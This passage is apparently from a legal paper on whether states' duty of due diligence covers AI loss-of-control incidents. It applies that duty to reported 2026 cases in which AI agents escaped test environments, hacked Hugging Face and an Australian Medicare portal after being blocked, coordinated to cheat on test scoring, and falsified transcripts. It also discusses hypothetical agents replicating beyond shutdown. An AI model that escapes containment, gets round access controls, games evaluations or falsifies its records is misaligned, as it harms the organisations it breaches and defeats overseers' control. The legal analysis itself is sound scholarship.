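A request for a new rule is stronger evidence against an existing duty when both would require the same thing. In the nuclear weapons case, the Court considered treaties that restricted where states could place or use those weapons. It concluded that the treaties might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one. A call for states to agree on mandatory outside testing similarly suggests that they are not yet obliged to require it. The November statements therefore weaken the claim that due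 diligence already includes specific safety measures more than they weaken the claim that some duty of care exists.

Britain's reasoning about cyberspace points to another risk for the sufficiency view. If states put outside testing and incident alerts into voluntary documents, a government could later cite the voluntary label as proof that the law requires neither. States could easily prevent this with a savings clause like the sentence the UN working group adopted in 2021. It would help even more if a few governments said which existing obligations they think apply to their supervision of the companies that train advanced AI.

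## Applying existing law to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several companies and an Australian government agency without being told to. The harm was small compared with the disasters that worry safety researchers, but lawyers can use the incidents to apply the duty of prevention to real facts. The Australian case is the most useful because the victim was a state.

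### What happened

The best-documented incident began as a routine test of how well AI models can hack. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test in July in an environment cut off from the internet, with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would show the models' true abilities. The agents escaped this environment and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend this and attributes much of the activity to a model it had not released.

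*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack for the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

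OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

Also in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports more than 18,000 posts. Nolan (2026) says in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about the episode for weeks.

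Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, and reported a fourth incident on 9 September. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the agents had internet access by mistake during tests, and Meta reported a similar incident. The business news site PYMNTS adds that the testing environment belonged to an outside firm and had weaknesses.

The main account of the Australian incident is Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on 24 September. On 18 June, OpenAI researchers used an internal model as an agent to look up public spending on medicine. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got round the blocks and reached files that were not public. Services Australia, which runs the portal, says the agent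 also wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information.

OpenAI's account is milder. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but has not confirmed in its published account that the agent wrote any files.

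### Which state owed Australia a duty

The United States is the state most likely to have owed a duty, because OpenAI is an American company and its researchers started the task. If the model ran on servers in a third country, that country might have owed a duty too, but it would have had little reason to suspect anything. Australia would not have to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States, because its complaint would be that the American government had failed to supervise OpenAI.

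### Sovereignty and intent

Australia's most natural complaint about an intrusion into a government computer is that it violated Australian sovereignty. Van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!, takes two grounds for such a violation from the Tallinn Manual 2.0. One is infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and the other is interference with, or usurpation of, inherently governmental functions.

On the territorial ground, Australia would probably rely on the files that the agent allegedly wrote, assuming the server was in Australia. The Manual's experts agreed that a cyber operation causing physical damage in another state can violate that state's sovereignty, but they disagreed about intrusions that neither damage a system nor stop it working. Reading files is an even weaker basis for a claim, since states routinely spy on one another and international law has no general ban on spying.

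The second ground is also doubtful. Publishing official health statistics is arguably a governmental function, but the agent does not seem to have interrupted it. Van Benthem suggests that the obligation may apply differently to systems that a government has designated as critical infrastructure, as Britain did with data centres in 2024. A statistics portal is an unlikely candidate for that status, and a much weaker one than the system that pays Medicare claims.

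States also disagree about whether this obligation exists as a separate rule. Van Benthem mentions the debate and assumes for the sake of analysis that it does, as France and the Netherlands maintain. Britain accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it creates a specific prohibition on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Unlawful intervention requires coercion, and the agent, which was looking for spending figures, did not coerce anyone. If Britain is right, the Medicare intrusion would not have been unlawful even if an American government agency had carried it out.

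The sovereignty rule restrains states' own conduct, so OpenAI could not violate it. The duty of prevention concerns what a state lets private actors do. The Corfu Channel duty connects the two rules because it concerns private acts contrary to another state's rights. To decide whether the intrusion was such an act, a lawyer could ask whether it would have violated Australia's sovereignty if the United States had done it.

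Van Benthem also asks whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent or some other mental element. This question matters most when a government runs the AI system itself, as in van Benthem's example of the defensive AI. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of fault, so the answer depends on what the sovereignty rule itself requires.

There is some precedent for treating an accident as a violation. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed that the radioactive debris had violated its sovereignty, although nobody had intended the satellite to land there. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million in a settlement that left the legal question undecided. Requiring intent would also give governments a reason not to understand their own AI systems, because the less they understood, the more easily they could deny having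 intended what the systems did.

The case for requiring intent is stronger when a state is accused of usurping another's functions, since it is hard to see how it could do that by mistake. For territorial violations, a threshold of damage seems better than an intent requirement, because it could exclude trivial accidents without excusing serious ones. It would also address a government's possible fear that, without an intent requirement, every stray piece of its software would put it in breach.

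Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. This apparent awareness would not supply the missing intent, because any intent the law requires must be that of the people acting for the state.

### Harm, foresight and precautions

The Medicare intrusion probably did not cause significant harm. The portal exists to publish statistics, nobody appears to have lost private data, and the main cost so far may be the investigation. Another obstacle to applying the International Law Commission's 2001 articles is that they cover only harm caused through physical consequences, and the intrusion did no physical damage.

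That would defeat most claims for compensation. But if the 2025 climate opinion applies beyond the environment, Australia could still complain about the risk. It could argue that giving a capable model internet access with too little supervision was dangerous, and that the same persistence directed at a hospital's network might have injured patients.

Whether the United States should have foreseen the risk depends on what was known by 18 June. OpenAI had seen models escape in late May, but a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's, and OpenAI did not describe those escapes publicly until August. The takeover of the German website became public only in September. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), AI safety researchers and policy analysts had been giving more general warnings for years. The American government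 could therefore have foreseen that agents might break into computers, though perhaps not that an agent researching health spending would do so.

However, due diligence includes trying to find out about risks. If the United States had required companies to report escapes from test environments promptly, it might have learned of the May episode before the Medicare intrusion. A government that chose not to ask for such reports is in a weak position to claim ignorance. The claim would be even weaker for a similar incident today, because The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

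The Corfu Channel duty helps Australia less because it requires knowledge of the particular act. American officials, unlike Albania's lookouts, could not see what was happening. OpenAI told Australia only after it had discovered the activity itself, according to *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026).

Australia's best argument is that the United States took too few precautions. According to the International Bar Association, the Trump administration largely dismantled Biden-era AI safeguards, which it regarded as barriers to innovation. The newsletter Platformer also stresses how lightly the United States regulates AI companies, and notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack. American law prohibits hacking, but the offence is mainly aimed at people who intend to hack and does not set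 rules for how companies supervise their models. A court would also have to consider state laws. Still, the United States has so much technical expertise that it would struggle to defend removing safeguards without replacing them.

Australia would also need to identify what a careful government would have required. A licence for dangerous hacking tests would not have covered this case, because the researchers had asked for ordinary desk research. Monitoring agents' actions would have been more useful. OpenAI says its products' system-level safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape. These examples show that monitoring was technically possible, but not that a careful government would have required it in June.

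A reporting requirement would be easier to justify, since it would impose little burden. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and did so by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia took another five days to alert the country's cyber security centre. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the trade publication Information Age, says that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. A more dangerous agent could have finished doing its damage long before anyone read the email.

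### What would follow from a breach

If Australia succeeded at every step, the United States would have to end its breach, presumably by supervising such work properly, and might have to promise not to repeat it. Compensation would probably be modest because it depends on the damage.

Albanese directed his response mostly at the company. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a government task force to review the incident. He also said the government would take advice on possible criminal offences and draw on the incident when drafting its AI standards law. His opening statement did not accuse the United States of breaching any duty. OpenAI apologised and promised its own task force in Australia, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

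Albanese did not mention any American duty to prevent the intrusion, which is some evidence against the view that existing law is sufficient. The Jerusalem Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website in apparent first* describes the intrusion as potentially the first time an AI had hacked a state website, so a government that believed in such a duty had an obvious occasion to invoke it. But allies have political reasons to avoid legal accusations, and the investigation had barely begun. The lack of a formal Australian complaint to Washington is therefore much weaker evidence against *opinio juris* than a complaint would have been for it.

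### When the victim is a company

The victim of the July attack, Hugging Face, is a private company, but this alone does not prevent a state from making a claim. The smelter at Trail also damaged private property, and the American government took up the matter. Nationality is a greater difficulty. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an American model hacking an American company. Another state would need to show harm on its own territory, such as harm to servers there, to claim compensation. A claim based on sovereignty would also be harder to make, because hosting AI models is not a governmental function.

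The other steps are easier than in the Medicare case. The harm was greater, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified. The danger was also easier to foresee, because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability with some safeguards off. The 2001 articles would require prior authorisation for this sort of activity.

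The duty to prevent such accidents could apply even though the victim was American. Agents that reach the internet can attack a foreign company as easily as a domestic one, so the test carried a cross-border risk. Another state could in principle have demanded better supervision beforehand, but other states were unlikely to know about the test.

A careful government might also have had few laws elsewhere to copy. Constantin notes that even Europe's AI rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI mainly blames. The United States could argue from this that regulators elsewhere had not done better, although a gap in European law would not excuse an American failure.

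Hugging Face dealt with OpenAI directly. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and for OpenAI to release the details of the hack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Other victims may have less bargaining power, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for companies that develop AI models.

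The German website case did involve a victim abroad, but thousands of unwanted posts on a programming wiki would probably not count as significant harm. How the law applies to Anthropic's incidents would depend largely on where the hacked companies were. Those incidents also suggest that a government should regulate outside testing firms, since the weakness was in one such firm's testing environment.

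### Agents that nobody can shut down

People could still regain control after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved, according to a company statement quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the METR report. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

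If agents in a future incident copied themselves to servers in 40 countries, disrupted hospitals and power supplies, and could not be shut down, some parts of the legal analysis would be easier. The harm would clearly be significant and at least partly physical, and the injured states would not need to rely on a disputed rule about sovereignty. The duty of prevention would still have applied to the country where the company tested the agents, and after the incidents of 2026 that country could hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

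Proving what happened becomes harder. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, concentrated on one week of activity, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They also relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, as participants in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, including one that had played a minor part in the attack. A foreign government investigating a larger and less cooperative swarm might have much worse evidence, and would probably have no right to enter the company's offices.

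Due diligence also works badly once the agents have spread. Each of the 40 countries must make reasonable efforts to remove the copies on its territory when it learns of them. A single surviving copy might be enough for the agents to spread again, so all 40 may need to succeed. Suppose each country has a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 succeed is then only about 13 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is still only about 67 per cent. The world could therefore fail to regain control even if every government fulfilled its duty.

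Existing law fails most clearly on the consequences of a breach. A court could order the home state to end its poor supervision, but that would not stop agents the state no longer controlled.

### What each view can claim

Supporters of the sufficiency view can fairly say that existing law was usable in the Medicare incident, because it provided a way to identify a responsible government and examine its conduct. Australia's claim for compensation is weak mainly because it suffered little damage, which is not a defect in the law. If the agent had stopped Medicare payments for a month, Australia would have had a far stronger claim, though it would still have had to overcome the limit to physical consequences.

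Supporters of the gap view can reply that several steps depended on disputed rules, and that the answer on precautions listed what a careful government might have done. Much of the evidence was also available only because companies chose to disclose it, sometimes months late. For agents that nobody can shut down, the duty is useful only before they escape, when other states are least likely to know that anything is wrong.

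The incidents are better evidence that existing law lacks detail and institutions than that it has no relevant rule. A requirement to report escapes promptly to other governments would have helped in most of these cases. States could derive such a requirement from the duty of due diligence, but in June 2026 American officials and OpenAI employees had no written deadline to consult.

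## Can the duty be enforced before harm occurs?

State responsibility is of little use against a permanent loss of control, because by the time a court found a breach, there might be nobody able to obey its judgment. International law allows a state that fears an accident abroad to act earlier by asking for information, demanding better supervision, seeking an urgent court order or putting pressure on the other government. Each step requires some proof, and several depend on the cooperation of the government that is failing to take care.

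### Notification and consultation

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention set out a procedure for dangerous activities. If a government's assessment shows a risk of significant cross-border harm, it must notify the states likely to suffer that harm and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Any of the states can ask for consultations, in which they must try in good faith to agree on precautions.

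The worried state cannot veto the activity. If the talks fail, the home state may still authorise it, as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. The Commission reasoned that such activities are lawful and normally important to the home state's economy, and governments would certainly say the same about AI development.

If a government receives no notice but learns from news reports that a foreign company plans to let thousands of AI agents run experiments without supervision, it can ask the home state to reconsider whether it should have given notice. The government must have reasonable grounds and explain them in a document, because the Commission requires more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". General warnings about human extinction would probably not be enough, but published tests in which a similar model escaped might well be. During the consultations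 that follow, the government can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary suspension of the activity.

In the consultations, the states must weigh the danger against the activity's benefits and the cost of precautions. They also consider the standards that the worried state applies to similar activities at home, so a country with no AI safety rules would have a weaker case for demanding strict ones abroad. It could strengthen its case by offering to pay for some of the precautions.

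This procedure suits a chemical works near a border better than an AI agent that can reach any country with an internet connection. The home state might have to notify almost every government. When information concerns many states, the Commission suggests sharing it through a competent international organisation, but states have not given any organisation that task for AI. A company could also replace the model under discussion during the six-month wait.

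In an emergency, the home state must notify the states at risk immediately and by the fastest means available. OpenAI's late email about the Medicare intrusion fell far short of this standard, although the duty binds governments, not companies. The 2025 climate opinion supports a customary duty to notify and consult, but the six-month wait and the temporary suspension are much harder to establish as custom.

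### Whether carelessness is already a breach

A worried state has a stronger case if the other government's lack of care breaks the law before any harm occurs. The main authority against finding such an early breach is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, which held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that the Belgrade government had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces who carried out the Srebrenica massacre in July 1995, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. The judges did not require proof that Belgrade could definitely have stopped the massacre, only that it had means to try and manifestly failed to use them.

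If the same rule governed loss of control, a government that let its AI companies take reckless risks would break the law only when the disaster happened, and in the worst case no one would then be able to complain about the breach.

The Court's 2025 statement that a breach need not cause harm is compatible with the 2007 judgment because the two duties require different things. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent a particular crime. The environmental duty arises from a risk and includes steps, such as impact assessment, that a government can neglect even if no damage follows.

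A government accused of neglecting AI safety could reply that the Court in 2025 was stating a general principle about responsibility, and that what counts as a breach still depends on the particular duty. That is a fair point, but the no-harm rule as applied to AI companies is much closer to the environmental duty than to the duty to prevent genocide, because it concerns managing risky but lawful activities.

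Procedural duties avoid much of this dispute, as the Pulp Mills case showed, but the remedy there was modest. Argentina obtained a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty, and the mill stayed open.

According to the climate opinion published by the United Nations, a state may have to revoke laws or administrative decisions to end a breach. The judges added that a competent court could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt an adequate one. A court might similarly order a government to start supervising its AI developers. It would probably not order the developers to stop work, because the International Law Commission says that a state's breach of its duty to prevent harm does not make the underlying activity unlawful.

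### Who may complain

The Court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states, so any state can demand that a breach end, even if the breach has not injured it. An uninjured state cannot claim compensation for itself, but the Court said it could demand reparation on behalf of the victims. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, still lists whether it can do so among the open questions, along with what happens to a claim for compensation if another state has already complained but asked only for the breach to end.

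The Court's reasoning was based on shared resources such as the atmosphere, so a state worried about AI would do better to argue that it is itself at risk. Nearly every country could make that argument if the danger is a worldwide loss of control, but it would still need evidence connecting a particular company's work to that danger.

### Urgent orders, consent and advisory opinions

International courts can order provisional measures, binding instructions to protect the parties' rights until the court decides the case. The International Court of Justice asks whether it appears to have jurisdiction, whether the rights claimed are plausible, and whether there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. It does not have to find a breach first, so it can order these measures even if carelessness alone does not breach international law.

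The Bosnian case shows that the International Court of Justice can act quickly, but also that a state may disobey its orders. Bosnia applied on 20 March 1993, and 19 days later the Court ordered the government in Belgrade to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. The Srebrenica massacre took place more than two years later. In 2007 the Court found that the government had disobeyed the order, but declined to award even symbolic compensation for this.

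Human extinction is irreparable, but it would be hard to prove that the risk was imminent. In 2006 the Court refused to halt construction of the Uruguayan mills, partly because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of pollution. The Court could refuse a government worried about AI for the same reason until an agent had already escaped. In 1973 the Court did tell France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia, although France considered the fallout harmless. But Australia could point to tests that France had already carried out and planned to repeat. France did not take part in the proceedings, and it tested again that year and the next.

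A more basic obstacle is that the Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Bosnia successfully relied on a clause in the Genocide Convention that gives the Court jurisdiction, but the customary no-harm rule has no such clause. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it, and China has no general acceptance in force. A state worried about an American or Chinese developer would therefore need a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures without the target state's consent, but both countries can veto its resolutions.

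People at risk may sometimes be able to go to court in the AI company's home state. The International Law Commission's articles say that a state must not deny foreigners access to its courts because of their nationality or because the damage would occur abroad. The Commission cites an agreement between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden under which somebody who may suffer from a neighbouring country's pollution can ask a court there to rule on precautions. A foreign hospital might similarly seek an order against an AI company, but only if the company's home state gave its own residents that right.

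Advisory opinions do not require the consent of the states they concern. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court whether the no-harm rule covers loss of control, and whether a government breaks it merely by failing to supervise. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* describes the Court's climate opinion as non-binding but of substantial legal, political and moral weight. The General Assembly requested that opinion in March 2023 and received it 28 months later. A similar request about AI is probably the best way for smaller states to clarify the duty before an accident, but the answer would not stop a dangerous experiment. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) suggests that unclear enforcement mechanisms and jurisdictional limits helped keep the Court from imposing stricter obligations on high-emitting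 companies.

### Countermeasures

A state can also act without a court by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are permitted in response to another state's breach. For example, a country that produces equipment for making advanced chips could suspend a trade agreement and withhold the equipment from a state that refused to supervise its AI developers. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

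A state can take countermeasures without the other state's consent, but it risks breaking the law itself. If a tribunal later decides that the other state had not breached any duty, the countermeasure was itself a breach. This risk is serious because it is so unclear how the no-harm rule applies to AI. The Commission also left open whether a state that has suffered no injury can use countermeasures on behalf of others.

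States can avoid the legal risk by taking steps that are unfriendly but lawful in any case, such as refusing to buy a company's models for government use. A country with a large market could exert real pressure this way, but a small country might mainly lose useful software.

### Secrecy and inspection

All these methods require evidence, and AI companies hold most of it. The 2001 articles let a home state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets or intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and the kind of harm that might result.

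This exception could cover much of what a worried state would want to see. A government might withhold a model's parameters to stop rivals from copying it, or withhold details of how an agent escaped to stop attackers from using them. Some of these reasons would be genuine, but another government given only a general description of the risk could not check whether the company's safeguards worked. Courts are also reluctant to force disclosure. In the Bosnian case, Serbia withheld parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records on security grounds, and the Court did not order it to produce them.

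No worldwide body has authority to inspect AI developers on behalf of other states. The dispute rules in the 2001 articles come closest to providing one. If two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. The other state cannot block it by refusing to appoint a member, because the UN Secretary-General can then appoint a single commissioner. Such commissions can usually question witnesses and visit sites, and both states must consider the commission's report in good faith.

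A fact-finding commission could be very useful in a dispute about whether a company's test environment was secure. But just appointing one could take nine months, with six for negotiation and three for choosing its members. There is also little reason to think that customary law obliges a state to accept one.

### Compensation for very large losses

The prospect of paying compensation can make companies and governments more careful before an accident. Insurers can also insist on precautions before they sell cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how insurance turns uncertain harms into costs that people can estimate and share. Major insurers have begun testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. Tran thinks insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and harm is easy to measure.

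For nuclear accidents, private insurance usually covers losses only up to a ceiling. Governments often have to pay beyond that, sometimes as a reinsurer of last resort, backing the insurers when nobody else will. Nuclear liability treaties also impose strict liability, so victims need not prove carelessness, and they "channel" claims to the plant's operator. Channelling would help victims know whom to sue if one company built an AI agent, another modified it and a third ran it. Tran considers these methods and pooled compensation funds potentially relevant to AI but does not propose a particular scheme, given the political and economic barriers to agreement. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies, whose products do not clearly provide a public good the way vaccines do.

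Even a generous scheme could be too small. If private insurance paid the first $1 billion of damage, the home state the next $9 billion and an international fund another $40 billion, a $1 trillion AI disaster would still leave 95 per cent of the loss uncovered.

A company's limited funds also weaken its incentive to take care. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing that trillion-dollar disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the money for the world, but not for the company's shareholders. Regulation can correct this problem, but liability alone cannot.

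A claim against the home state has a different weakness, which is the difficulty of proving causation. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide because the International Court of Justice could not conclude with sufficient certainty that proper efforts would have averted it. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) examines the court's reasoning. Foster (2025) argues that the climate opinion offers a possible way to prove causation, but this depends on climate science that has no equivalent for AI. A state that won might still recover less than its full loss, since Oyarzábal supports a safeguard against "crippling" compensation in the International Law Commission's current work on the subject.

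The International Law Commission has also drafted principles on sharing losses from hazardous activities, and these principles do not affect claims against states. But they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, which is limited to physical consequences, so they could exclude victims whose losses were purely digital.

### Whether a treaty would do better

Supporters of the sufficiency view can reply that enforcement is weak throughout international law. A state also needs another state's consent to sue it over fishing, borders or trade, and a new legal category for loss of control would not change that. They would be right about a treaty that only defined loss of control and required governments to prevent it. Such a treaty would give a worried state a clearer rule to cite, but no better way to find out what was happening in a foreign laboratory or to stop it.

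States can use a treaty to create things that custom cannot, such as a staff of inspectors. They can also consent to a court's jurisdiction before anyone knows which country's company will cause trouble. This is valuable because a government already under suspicion has good reason to refuse. In 2001, Ireland used the compulsory procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to challenge a British nuclear fuel plant beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not consider the matter urgent enough to halt the plant, but within a month it ordered both governments to exchange information about the risks.

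Treaties can also specify what a warning must contain. The 2001 articles require states to provide "all relevant and available information" in an emergency. The convention on notifying nuclear accidents lists details such as the time and place, the facility involved, the likely cause and the predicted spread of radioactive material. An equivalent for AI could require governments to report which model has escaped, what systems it can reach and whether copies are still running.

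Treaty powers are useful only if states are willing to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand an inspection of another party's site at short notice, but no party did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a demand amounts to an accusation. Routine inspections, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would probably suit AI better, because inspectors would come whether or not anybody suspected a breach.

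A party can also leave a treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. This is a reason to keep the customary duty in force alongside any agreement.

States could agree to inspections, incident reports and a court's jurisdiction as ways of carrying out their existing duty of prevention, so the argument for inspection does not depend on creating a new legal category.
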